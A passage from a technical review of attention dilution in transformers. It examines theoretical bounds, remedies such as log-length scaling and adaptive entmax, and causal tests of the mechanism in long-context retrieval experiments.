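Later parts of the network can also restore a weak signal. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which each instruction to write, read or ignore comes with one binary digit, and the model must recall the last digit written. They prove a version of the dilution bound but note that dilution need not affect the output, because the value matrix can map ignored tokens to zero and layer normalisation can enlarge what is left. If the relevant value is (1, −1) and its weight is 0.02, the head outputs (0.02, −0.02), which normalisation turns back into (1, −1).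 In a deployed model, normalisation restores the signal less completely because it acts on the whole residual stream and enlarges everything else in it too.

On this argument, only the number of writes matters, because writes are the tokens that compete. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences with about 26 writes and tested them on sequences of the same length with either about 115 or about 3. The transformers made errors on both test sets. Dilution could explain the errors on the sequences with about 115 writes, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but it is unlikely to explain the errors on those with about 3, which had fewer competing writes than the training sequences.

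Many relevant tokens can also share the weight. If 1% of a text is relevant and each relevant token leads by 5, together they hold 60% of the weight at every length. In a million tokens each one has only 0.006%, but their combined weight has not fallen. Liu and colleagues observe that attending to every write of the correct type solves their task as well as attending to the last one.

### Parity and the first symbol

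The best-known use of dilution to prove that transformers fail is in Hahn (2019), *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. Hahn proved that self-attention cannot model periodic finite-state languages or hierarchical structure unless the number of layers or heads grows with the input length. The standard example of a periodic language is parity, which asks whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, restate Hahn's central lemma, that changing one symbol changes the output by at most a constant divided by n, the string's length. Flipping any digit reverses the parity, so on long strings the probabilities the model assigns to odd and even must both approach one half.

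Chiang and Cholak replied by building a two-layer transformer that answers correctly at every length. One head computes the share of ones, and later steps test whether the corresponding count is odd or even. For even n, the number that decides the answer is

$$s = \pm\frac{2\tanh c}{n^{2}}$$

where c is a positive constant and the sign gives the parity. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 50.00004%. A program that always picks the likelier answer would never be wrong, while one that samples from the probabilities would do no better than a coin. Rounding matters too. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are 0.004 apart, so the model could not tell neighbouring counts apart in strings of more than about 256 digits.

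Layer normalisation can remove the lack of confidence. In its original definition, it divides by the standard deviation, however small, and Chiang and Cholak prove that the error measure can then come arbitrarily close to zero. But real implementations add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. When ε is 0.00001, one normalisation can enlarge a signal at most 316-fold, so Hahn's lemma applies again. Several normalisations in a row can multiply this enlargement, which makes the constant in the lemma large and the input length at which the lemma matters hard to calculate.

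None of this means a transformer can learn parity. Chiang and Cholak could not train one to do so, and a tiny change to one weight broke the solution they had built by hand. They conclude that whether a network can recognise a language, whether it can do so confidently, and whether it can learn to do so are separate questions.

Their other task shows dilution more directly. The model has to report whether a string begins with a one. Consider a simple model in which every symbol votes for its own value and the first has a lead of c. It is correct on every string only if

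$$c > \log(n-1)$$

This is the half-weight condition again, since in the worst case all the other symbols count toward the opposite answer. By the same formula, a model that had learned just enough for strings of 10 symbols would get about 60% of random strings of 1,000 symbols right. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained on strings of 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000.

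### Finding the largest item

Veličković and colleagues tested a single attention head, with MLPs before and after it, on a similar task. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The model had to name the class of the highest-priority item. They trained it on sets of up to 16 items and averaged the results over ten runs. They also tried an "adaptive temperature", which sharpens the softmax when the weights are widely spread.

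| Items | 16 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98.6% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the head had lost nearly all its ability by 16,384 items. The attention weights spread out as the sets grew, which the theorem requires.

But larger sets also make the task harder by bringing the highest priorities closer together. The average gap between the top two is 0.06 among 16 items and 0.00006 among 16,384. If scores rise linearly with priority, the top item's weight is roughly 1/(1 + n/δ), where n is the number of items and δ is the spread of their scores. The top item then gets half the weight only if the spread is as large as n, so the spread would have to grow from 16 to 16,384. If the distractors all had the same score, the top item's lead over them would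 only have to grow from 2.8 to 9.7. The experiment therefore combines dilution with an increasingly fine comparison, and its failure rates would overstate how hard it is to find one sentence that clearly fits a question.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that dilution must eventually cause errors on such a task, because the attention weight falls below the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The proof guarantees errors only once the number of items reaches e^δ divided by that precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, this is 8.4 million items even when δ is zero, so the proof does not explain an accuracy of 54% at 1,024 items.

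They then fine-tuned Gemma 2B on thirty algorithms written out as text. Adaptive temperature helped on nearly all of them, but only when the model trained with it. Adding it to an already trained model did not work well, partly because many numbers in the texts span several tokens, and a head should not concentrate on just one token.

### Multiplying scores by the logarithm of the length

If the required lead grows with log n, the obvious remedy is to multiply every score by s log n, where s is a constant. In the example with equal distractors, this changes the weight to

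$$w = \frac{1}{1+n^{\,1-s\Delta}}$$

| sΔ | Weight at 1,000 | Weight at 128,000 | Weight at 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 9% | 6% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 80% | 91% | 94% | 100% |

The limit has a sharp boundary at sΔ = 1, but the change is gradual at realistic lengths. When sΔ is 0.9, the weight is still 20% at a million tokens and falls below 1% only at about 10²⁰ tokens.

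With this scaling, Chiang and Cholak's models learned the first-symbol task perfectly from every training length. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, scaling raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4 when the models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and translated longer ones. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

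Too much scaling causes a different failure. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analyse tokens that all lie at the same angle to one another, with query, key and value matrices that leave vectors unchanged. Each token then matches itself best. If the cosine of the angle is ρ, its lead is 1 − ρ, and the boundary for a multiplier γ log n lies at

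$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Suppose there are no residual connections and the tokens are 60 degrees apart, which makes γ = 2 the critical value. In the limit, a smaller γ makes all tokens point the same way after one layer. A larger γ makes every token attend only to itself, so the angles stay at 60 degrees and no information moves between positions. At exactly γ = 2, the angles shrink to 37 degrees.

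### Which scaling law is right

Other analyses give different laws, and some released models use the square of log n. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, study keys scattered at random over a sphere in d dimensions. As keys are added, some fall ever closer to the query, so the softmax must become sharper to separate them. The critical multiplier grows as

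$$n^{2/(d-1)}$$

A power of n eventually outgrows any power of log n. The table shows what happens over lengths that people use.

| Law | Growth of the multiplier from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Square root of log n | 1.4 times |
| log n | 2 times |
| (log n)² | 4 times |
| n^(2/(d−1)), d = 3 | 1,000 times |
| n^(2/(d−1)), d = 64 | 1.25 times |

The law that grows fastest in the limit grows slowest in 64 dimensions, the size of a key in gpt-oss. This comparison is only indicative, because the limit assumes that some keys come close to the query, and a million random keys are too few for that in 64 dimensions. The keys of a trained model may also vary in far fewer than 64 directions. Bruno and colleagues argue that the laws do not contradict one another because each describes a different arrangement of competing scores.

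Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, turn that idea into a measurement. For every gap t below the top score, they count the tokens N(t) within that gap, including the top one. The critical multiplier is

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0}\frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

When all distractors have the same gap Δ, this gives log(n + 1)/Δ, which matches the formula above. Now suppose the best match has nine near copies at a gap of 0.1 and a million other tokens at a gap of 10. Separating the best match from its copies takes a multiplier of 23, but a multiplier of 1.4 is enough to put about 90% of the weight on the best match and its copies together. If all ten contain the same answer, the relevant multiplier is 1.4, even though Λ is 23. A reader who uses Λ should therefore check whether the task requires telling the closest competitors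 apart.

Hayase and Karakida tested their rule on two models, writing the multiplier as a power of log n. Qwen-7B-Chat, which had trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, predicted longer texts best with an exponent of about 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2 at 32,768. The counts, made from attention scores alone, gave about 2.3 and 1.75. A 124-million-parameter GPT that learned its own multipliers had exponents between 0.35 and 0.46, while the counts gave 0.52 to 0.69. The rule correctly placed the exponent above or below 1 in all eight comparisons, but these covered only two models, and each Qwen estimate came from four lengths.

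The choice of exponent has only a modest effect on the multiplier at these lengths. In the Qwen test, the multiplier was the ratio of log n to the log of the training length, raised to the exponent. At 32,768 tokens, it is 1.15 for an exponent of 1 and 1.33 for an exponent of 2. The theory takes the scores as given, so nobody can use it to predict the right exponent from a model's design.

### Exact zeros and selected blocks

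Another remedy replaces the softmax with a function that can ignore tokens completely. α-entmax, which Vasylenko and colleagues studied, gives token i the weight

$$p_i = \big[(\alpha-1)z_i-\tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where z_i is its score, the subscript + turns negative numbers into zero, and τ is a threshold chosen so that the weights add up to one. As α approaches 1, this becomes the softmax. For one relevant token and any number of equal distractors, the relevant token takes all the weight once its lead reaches 1/(α − 1). With α = 1.5, their setting, a lead of 2 is enough at a million tokens, where the softmax needs 13.8 to give the token even half.

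A fixed threshold can also discard tokens that are relevant to the head. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore added an adaptive version, in which each head learns how much to sharpen or soften its scores as the text grows. They trained small models on texts of 64 tokens to look up values by their keys, and language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. The language models were tested on finding a "needle", a single item hidden in a long text.

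| Rule | Lookup, 4,096 tokens | Lookup, 65,536 tokens | Needle, 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Softmax with log-length scaling | 98.3% | 26.7% | 75.2% |
| Fixed entmax | 92.7% | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| Adaptive entmax | 99.6% | 95.3% | 97.4% |

The ordinary softmax still worked at 64 times the training length, which a reader of the limit theorem might not expect. No method was best on every task. On copying a text of 4,096 tokens, log-length scaling scored 95.8% and adaptive entmax 86.6%. Every method failed at sorting lists eight times the training length. The paper reports that fixed entmax fell to zero on copying, but the first five figures in that row match those for reversing a text, so one of the rows may be a misprint.

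A third approach lets a head attend only to selected blocks of text, so the n in the weight formula becomes the number of selected tokens. With 2,048 of them, a token with a lead of 7.6 keeps half the weight, however long the whole text is. But the head cannot use a token if the selection drops its block. If the model ranks blocks of 64 tokens by the average of their keys, one token with a lead of 12 raises its block's score by only 0.19. Selecting single tokens can fail as well. When Vasylenko and colleagues kept only the 32 highest scores, accuracy on the lookup task fell from 99.9% at twice the training length to 6.2% at four times, where ordinary softmax still scored 100%.

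### What a successful remedy shows about the theory

Finding the needle takes more than avoiding dilution. Fixed entmax can give distractors zero weight, but models using it found the needle in only 1.2% of tests. Models using log-length scaling, which leaves some weight on every token, found it in 75.2%. The attention head also has to give the right token the highest score and keep the other tokens it needs, and a theory of dilution does not predict whether training achieves either.

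The flip-flop experiments support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed heads to concentrate their attention, which cut errors about tenfold but never to zero. In one small model, late positions in a long sequence put almost all their weight on recent read instructions, which held no useful information. As in the sparse design that Hu and colleagues tested, concentrating attention does not help when the wrong token ranks first. This also helps explain why adaptive temperature improved results so little on the largest-item task.

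A remedy is better evidence for the theory when it helps only where the theory predicts a problem. Log-length scaling met this standard in translation, where it helped with sentences longer than those in training and made no significant difference otherwise. Adaptive entmax did not meet it, because it also improved word prediction on LAMBADA, a test with short passages, lowering perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 52.4 to 41.6. Dilution should matter little in short passages, so some of the gain on long texts may also have another cause.

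## Testing the proposed cause inside a model

Log-length scaling and adaptive entmax both improved retrieval from long texts, but better answers do not show that a remedy worked by counteracting dilution. To find out, researchers have to look inside the model, which they can do only if they trained it themselves or its weights are public. Testing a proposed mechanism takes four steps:

1. Measure the quantity that the theory names, such as the attention weight on the relevant text.
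2. Check that this quantity changes before the failure or together with it.
3. Change the quantity deliberately, confirm that it moved, and leave everything else alone as far as possible.
4. See whether performance follows. Ideally, producing the fault in a healthy model causes the failure, and repairing the fault in a failing model removes it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains which claims each kind of evidence supports. Measurements alone support only the claim that two things occur together. An intervention supports the claim that changing one thing changes another on the prompts tested. It does not establish that the behaviour has no other mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to other prompts.

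*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) is a good example of testing a proposed cause by both reproducing the failure and reducing it. Language models do worse on multiple-choice questions when the answer options come before the passage they refer to. The proposed cause is the mask, which prevents the options from attending to later text. In 21 models, blocking attention from the options to the passage reproduced the problem even when the passage came first. Copying the options' internal vectors from the better order into the worse one raised accuracy by 6.0 points on average.

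### What a correlation can show

Many studies measure dilution without testing whether it causes errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports correlations of −0.68 to −0.74 between attention entropy and the accuracy of individual reasoning steps, in five open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Dilution would produce this pattern, but so would differences in difficulty, if harder steps both spread attention and lead to more errors.

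Better controls can rule out some of the alternatives. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts and asked five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters for the code. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave the correct code at least 96% of the time in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when the rest of the text was neutral. When Liu filled the same space with statements in the same format, its accuracy fell to 11–21%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. Over 126,473 trials on shorter texts, the attention weight on the correct statement explained 35 to 58% of the variance in the models' error, compared with 2 to 8% for the logarithm of the length.

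These results fit the softmax formula, under which near matches interfere most, and count against the simpler claim that length itself causes the failures. But the contradictory statements also make the question ambiguous. If two statements give the river different codes, a model that divides its probability evenly between them loses 0.69 nats even if its attention works correctly. In texts with no contradiction, attention weight explained only 2 to 10% of the variance. Liu did not intervene on the attention weights and calls the evidence predictive, not causal.

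### Searching ten thousand documents

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, went further and tried to repair the fault. They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to find documents through attention alone. Its prompt contains documents, each with a four-digit code, followed by a query, and the model has to output the code of the relevant document. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or nearly a million tokens.

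The design avoids the common complication of positions the model has not seen in training. Position numbers restart at the beginning of every document, so a larger collection adds no new ones.

They measured how much of the attention output at layer 19 came from the relevant document. BlockSearch settles on the first digit of its answer at about this layer. They then trained or ran versions with three remedies:

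- A learned sink is an extra softmax term like the one in gpt-oss.
- Log-length scaling here takes the number of documents as the length.
- Document routing keeps the 256 documents with the highest scores at layer 16 and hides the others from later layers.

The comparison system is a dense retriever, which turns each document and each query into a single vector and returns the document whose vector is closest to the query's. It started from the same base model and used the same training data. The table shows how often each system ranked the right document first on MS MARCO, a collection of web searches.

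| Documents | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant document's share of layer output | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| BlockSearch | 95.8% | 75.2% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |
| With learned sink | 96.5% | 75.2% | 45.2% | 21.2% | 2.5% |
| With log-length scaling | 95.5% | 74.5% | 49.8% | 33.8% | 16.5% |
| With routing | 96.0% | 74.5% | 50.7% | 38.2% | 18.8% |
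| With scaling and routing | 95.5% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| Dense retriever | 95.5% | 75.2% | 52.8% | 38.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini-3-flash, no special training | 95.0% | 72.8% | 52.0% | 35.0% | 16.2% |

These percentages come from the paper's results tables. For 10,000 documents, its text instead gives 17.8% for scaling and 20.0% for scaling with routing. The differences are five and two queries out of 400, too few to affect any conclusion.

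**Separating dilution from a harder search.** The dense retriever doesn't apply a softmax across the collection, so dilution cannot affect it, yet its accuracy also fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Larger collections contain more near matches. Gollapudi and colleagues chose 24 misleading documents for each query, and their sampling method puts an average of 0.25 of these in the smallest collection and all 24 in the largest. Dilution might therefore explain only the gap between BlockSearch and the dense retriever. That gap is zero at 1,000 documents, 9 points at 2,500 and 20 points from 5,000 onward. The relevant document's share of the output had already fallen to 0.74 before the gap opened, as it would have to if dilution caused the gap.

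The same comparison suggests another explanation for Gemini's fall from 95.0% to 16.2%, which Gollapudi and colleagues present as evidence that the collapse is not specific to their model. Gemini stays within four points of the dense retriever at every size, so the harder search could explain the whole decline. Nobody outside Google can measure Gemini's attention weights to check.

HotpotQA, where each question has two relevant documents, gives better evidence of a fault in BlockSearch itself. At 10,000 documents, the dense retriever still scored 79.5%, while BlockSearch scored 0.5%. Log-length scaling raised BlockSearch's score to 56.8%, and routing raised it to 78.5%.

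When the collection grew 20-fold, the typical attention weight on the relevant document fell from 0.823 to 0.0018 in the six heads of layer 19 that carry the retrieval signal. The odds fell by a factor of about 2,800. If the scores had stayed the same, the odds would have fallen by a factor of 20, leaving a weight of about 0.19. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in the number of documents accounts for 3.00 of the 7.94 nats lost, and the rest comes from the relevant document's score falling relative to the others.

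The relevant document's highest score fell from 25.3 to 13.9 as the collection grew, a drop that is not part of the standard dilution argument. In BlockSearch, documents do not attend to one another, so the relevant document has almost the same keys in a large collection as in a small one. The change must therefore be in the query vector, which earlier layers build after attending to the whole collection. Dilution in those layers might be responsible, but measurements at layer 19 can't establish this. A direct test would be to copy the layer-19 query vector from a run with 500 documents into a run with 10,000 and see whether the score recovers.

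The paper gives conflicting figures for how well the heads find the relevant document. In the text, the share of queries for which at least one head at layer 19 ranked that document first fell from 98% to 8%, but a row in the main results table puts it close to 100% at every size. The figures in the text are more credible because they agree with the abstract and the layer-by-layer analysis. If the table were right, the heads would still be finding the document and normalisation would be the only problem.

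The theory gives little reason to expect the sink to work as a remedy, because it reduces the weights of relevant and irrelevant documents by the same factor. The researchers had switched it off for testing, and switching it back on raised accuracy at 10,000 documents only from 2.5% to 2.8%. According to the theory, log-length scaling should help, and it closed most of the gap to the dense retriever.

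But scaling raised the weight on the relevant document to only 0.019, about ten times the weight without scaling but far below the 0.823 in a small collection. The scaled model's accuracy of 16.5% was still close to the dense retriever's. A head can therefore give the relevant document 2% of its weight and still support retrieval about as good as the task allows, so restored weight cannot fully explain a remedied model's accuracy.

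Accuracy follows the weight quite closely. At 5,000 documents, the original BlockSearch had a weight of 0.018 and an accuracy of 18.8%, while the scaled model had a weight of 0.057 and an accuracy of 33.8%. At 10,000 documents, the scaled model's weight and accuracy were almost the same as the original's at 5,000. This is encouraging for the theory, but a better query vector would also raise both the weight and the accuracy.

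Routing is harder to interpret because it both reduces the competition and returns the later layers to 256 documents, the number used in training. The paper does not report the attention weight under routing, so the third step of the test is incomplete for the remedy that worked best on HotpotQA. Routing to 512 or 1,024 documents, or training with a different number, would help to separate the effect of less competition from the effect of a familiar document count.

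### Stable attention that still fails

Hu and colleagues used their 345-million-parameter models to compare several attention designs and position encodings on three tasks: finding a single hidden item, finding the right item among similar ones, and following a chain of variables that refer to one another. For sparse designs, which select blocks of text, they also recorded whether a block containing the required evidence ranked first in at least one layer.

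The first four rows of the table use the same position encoding, HoPE, which rotates only part of each query and key. HiLS, which some of the same researchers developed, is a sparse design that summarises blocks with special landmark tokens. All results are for 32,000 tokens, and "drift" is the average change in attention entropy from its value at the training length of about 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Entropy drift (nats) | Single item | Similar items | Variable chain | Evidence ranked first, single item |
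|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.66 | 75% | 4% | 5% | – |
| DashAttention | 1.03 | 13% | 1% | 7% | 6% |
| Native Sparse Attention | 0.22 | 25% | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| HiLS | 0.15 | 100% | 89% | 67% | 100% |
| Full attention with log scaling | 0.85 | 100% | 97% | 18% | – |
| HiLS, learned distance bias | 0.64 | 99% | 88% | 59% | 100% |
| HiLS, no position encoding | 1.36 | 44% | 16% | 6% | 91% |
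| HiLS, standard rotation | 1.67 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

For full attention, the evidence for dilution is good. At 16,000 tokens, entropy had already risen by 0.71 nats, but the model still found single items 99% of the time. Retrieval failed as entropy rose further. The intervention was also small and needed no retraining. At 64,000 tokens, it multiplied the queries by about 1.21, and success rates on the three tasks rose from 1% to 100%, from 0% to 83%, and from 0% to 21%.

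On the third task, full attention followed variable chains correctly in 54% of tests at 8,000 tokens, and scaling never brought accuracy back near that level at longer context lengths. Scaling apparently restores the model's ability to find items but not to link several of them, so something besides dilution limits it.

Native Sparse Attention fails despite its steady entropy because it ranks blocks poorly, and it already did so at the training length. There, it ranked the right block first in 29% of single-item tests, compared with 97% for HiLS. DashAttention and full attention with log scaling had fairly similar drift, but one found a single item in 13% of tests and the other in 100%.

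Good ranking isn't enough to ensure a correct answer either. Without position encoding, HiLS ranked the right block first in at least one layer in 91% of single-item tests but answered only 44% correctly. One layer may have found the evidence while the layers that produce the answer didn't use it.

Within HiLS, position encoding alone determined whether the model succeeded. All four versions select the same number of blocks. At 8,000 tokens, they all found single items at least 99% of the time. At 16,000 tokens, the version with standard rotation scored zero on every task. Longer texts take some of its rotations into ranges that never occurred in training. A method called YaRN, which slows these rotations, restored single-item retrieval at 16,000 tokens to 100% without retraining. But YaRN also sharpens attention, and sharpening alone had a large effect in the full-attention model. Researchers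 would have to test the two changes separately to attribute the recovery to positions.

The version without any position encoding failed more gradually, and further training made the failure worse. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average score rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128,000. Over the same period, a token's absolute position became easier to read from the model's internal vectors. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned position patterns specific to short texts. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but they did not remove the position information to see whether long-text retrieval recovered.

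### Why attention patterns can mislead

Attention weights often don't show where a head's information comes from, which makes measurements of attention less useful. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied sequences of brackets such as "[()]", in which every bracket must close in the right order. A model could predict the next closing bracket by attending to the most recent bracket that is still open, but they proved that a two-layer transformer can also solve the task with perfectly uniform attention at any length.

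The model succeeds because a matched pair of brackets can contribute vectors that cancel out. In "([]", the vectors for "[" and "]" add up to zero, so only "(" contributes to the average, and layer normalisation can enlarge that contribution however small it has become. This works even though the model's attention is as diluted as possible by the usual measure. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention were more than 99% accurate. When they let two-layer models learn their own attention, accuracy was at least 97%, but the attention patterns from different training runs differed almost 80% as much as random patterns would.

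Researchers have disputed whether attention explains a model's predictions since at least 2019. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts, Jain and Wallace showed that year that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction. Serrano and Smith, also in 2019, found that attention weights were only weakly related to other measures of a word's importance.

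Later experiments have found mismatches between attention and causal effect in both directions. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), about a small transformer for a number-theory problem, the input with the largest causal effect received almost no attention. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), about a model for tabular data, describes two first-layer heads with equally concentrated attention, only one of which had a large effect when removed.

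Gollapudi and colleagues' measure is more informative than attention weight alone because it includes the value vectors and the output matrix. A head can attend strongly to a token whose value vector is close to zero, in which case the token adds little to the head's output. Also, after the first layer, a position holds information about more than its own word. Attention to a full stop may therefore transfer information about the whole sentence, even though a full stop has little meaning itself. The measure still covers only one layer's output, which later layers may not use or may reverse.

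### Interventions that change more than intended

An experimenter who changes attention should first confirm that it changed where it should matter under the theory. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in four models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%, but two models did not improve, one showed signs of getting worse, and the fourth had mixed results. They conclude that average attention mostly describes the computation and doesn't control it. They confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, but the important null results are at distances of 40 to 90. The experiment is also weak evidence about dilution of relevant text, because it directed attention to grammatical words regardless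 of their relevance.

Removing the supposed cause can introduce a new problem. Earlier researchers had tried to isolate the effect of length by hiding filler text from attention while leaving the position numbers unchanged. If the dilution theory is right, hiding the filler should help or make no difference, because fewer tokens compete for attention. When Liu hid 32,000 tokens of neutral text this way, accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by 46 points, although the same text had not lowered accuracy when visible. The hidden text leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which the model never encountered in training. Without the comparison with visible text, the loss would have looked like an effect of length.

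Some interventions cannot isolate the quantity of interest. The experiments in *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) changed how quickly attention declines with distance, and this changed the prediction error. The paper notes that the result does not separate the effect of the weight on distant tokens from the effects of other changes, such as a change in entropy.

A repair can also succeed through a different mechanism from the one that caused the fault. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes more generally that a successful intervention need not confirm an account of what the unmodified model does. For example, adding the correct answer's vector to the final residual stream would fix almost any wrong answer, whether the cause was dilution, bad ranking or a fact the model never learned. Log-length scaling is much more specific, but it sharpens every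 head it applies to, including heads not involved in retrieval.

Researchers often change one component at a time by activation patching, which replaces the component's output on one prompt with its output on another. Changing only one at a time can miss causes that involve two components. If either of two heads can supply the answer, changing one may have no effect even though changing both would make the model fail. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examined 185 runs on three models with up to about 9 billion parameters. In 171 of them, the interaction they had predicted was more than ten times as visible when they changed both sites together.

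Such interactions can also be small. In a well-studied group of heads in GPT-2, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by only 2.6% of its usual size in the median run. Changing one head at a time would have given fairly accurate results there, but Kadu and colleagues had to change heads together to establish this.

### From small models to deployed ones

The two repair experiments, on BlockSearch and on Hu and colleagues' models, used far smaller models than most chatbots and tested them at 39 to 64 times their training length. Many deployed models have trained on much longer texts than these models did. MSA-4B, a retrieval model trained on long texts and about seven times the size of BlockSearch, scored 16.0% on MS MARCO at 10,000 documents, where BlockSearch scored 0.2%. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and training, but it shows that the near-total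 collapse is not inevitable for transformers.

BlockSearch is also specialized. It was trained only to output document codes, which lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 40.2% to 33.6%. A chatbot may use different attention heads to locate evidence. It can also quote a passage in its reasoning text before answering, which repeats the relevant words and puts them closer to the answer.

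The weight at which retrieval fails depends on the model and the task, so BlockSearch's figure of 0.019 should not be applied to a chatbot. The weight also fell in a version of BlockSearch built on SmolLM2-360M, a model from another family, where the relevant document's share of the output dropped from 0.64 to nearly zero. Two small models are still weak evidence about a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. However, Native Sparse Attention's failure is enough to refute the general claim that stable entropy guarantees retrieval, regardless of how larger models behave.

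Log-length scaling can work without retraining, which makes larger open models practical to test next. Researchers could find the heads that retrieve a passage in a short text, track the passage's attention weight and rank in those heads as the text grows, and sharpen attention only there. In gpt-oss-120b, they would look for these heads in the 18 layers that attend to the whole text. If dilution causes the errors, sharpening should help most where the right passage still ranks first but has lost weight. Where another passage ranks first, sharpening would give more weight to the wrong text.

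## Testing the predicted failure in deployed models

Outsiders cannot read the attention weights of a closed model, so they have to test a theory using only the model's inputs and outputs. They can test whether a question about a fixed fact gets harder to answer as more text competes with that fact for attention, as the theory of attention dilution predicts. Many models do get worse as their input grows, but long inputs differ from short ones in several ways, and dilution is only one possible reason for the decline.

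The best-known early result already raised this problem. In "Lost in the Middle" (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models were often most accurate when the information they needed was near the beginning or end of a long input, so accuracy plotted against position formed a U (recounted in Bryson, *Make It Show Its Work First*, 2026). Dilution alone does not produce a U, because the weight in the softmax formula depends on the scores and the number of competitors, not on the fact's position. Something else, such as the position encoding or the mask, must have contributed.

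### Longer inputs with easy retrieval

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the search from the task. They put the evidence for a short problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and padding in between. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions), HumanEval (programming) and VarSum, a task they created in which the model adds up three of 50 listed numbers.

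In separate runs, the researchers asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With essays padding the input to up to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. At about 7,000 tokens, VarSum accuracy had already fallen by 59% from a baseline of 96%, while recitation had fallen by only 8%.

They then replaced the essays with spaces, moved the spaces in front of the evidence, and finally prevented the models from attending to the padding at all. These changes help separate the effect of dilution from the effect of unfamiliar distances between the evidence and the question. Both open models, Llama and Mistral-7B, encode the distance between two tokens, so padding placed before the evidence does not change the distance from the evidence to the question.

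| Padding of 30,000 tokens | Points lost | Dilution predicts | Unfamiliar distance predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces between evidence and question | 7 to 48 | Loss | Loss |
| Spaces before the evidence | Up to 20 | Loss | No loss |
| Hidden tokens between evidence and question | 8 to 50 | No loss | Loss |

Performance fell even when the spaces came before the evidence, which suggests that unfamiliar distance is not the only cause. It also fell when tokens were hidden, so dilution is probably not the only cause either. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance, and they connect this to earlier work that attributes such losses to the uneven mix of positions in training.

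However, subtracting one row from another does not give dilution's share of the loss. On HumanEval, Llama lost 50 points with hidden padding but only 19.4 with visible spaces. If hiding the padding only removed competition, it could not do more harm than leaving the padding visible. Liu's experiment with hidden filler text had the same result. Thousands of consecutive spaces are also not a fully neutral form of padding, because they are unlike almost anything in a model's training data.

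"Perfect retrieval" on the recitation test shows that the model can find the evidence when asked for it, but not that it did so while solving the problem. Copying may be easier, because each copied word helps locate the next, while VarSum requires three separate look-ups. In one of the published examples, with 25,000 spaces in the prompt, a model wrote that x2 equals 100 and then, three steps later, that it did not have the value of x2. In this case, the failure came after the model had found the evidence and written it down.

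Du and colleagues recovered much of Mistral's lost accuracy by changing the software around the model. They had it recite the evidence first and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. On GSM8K problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it achieved without padding. A product that extracts quotations before answering could therefore hide a weakness that the model still has.

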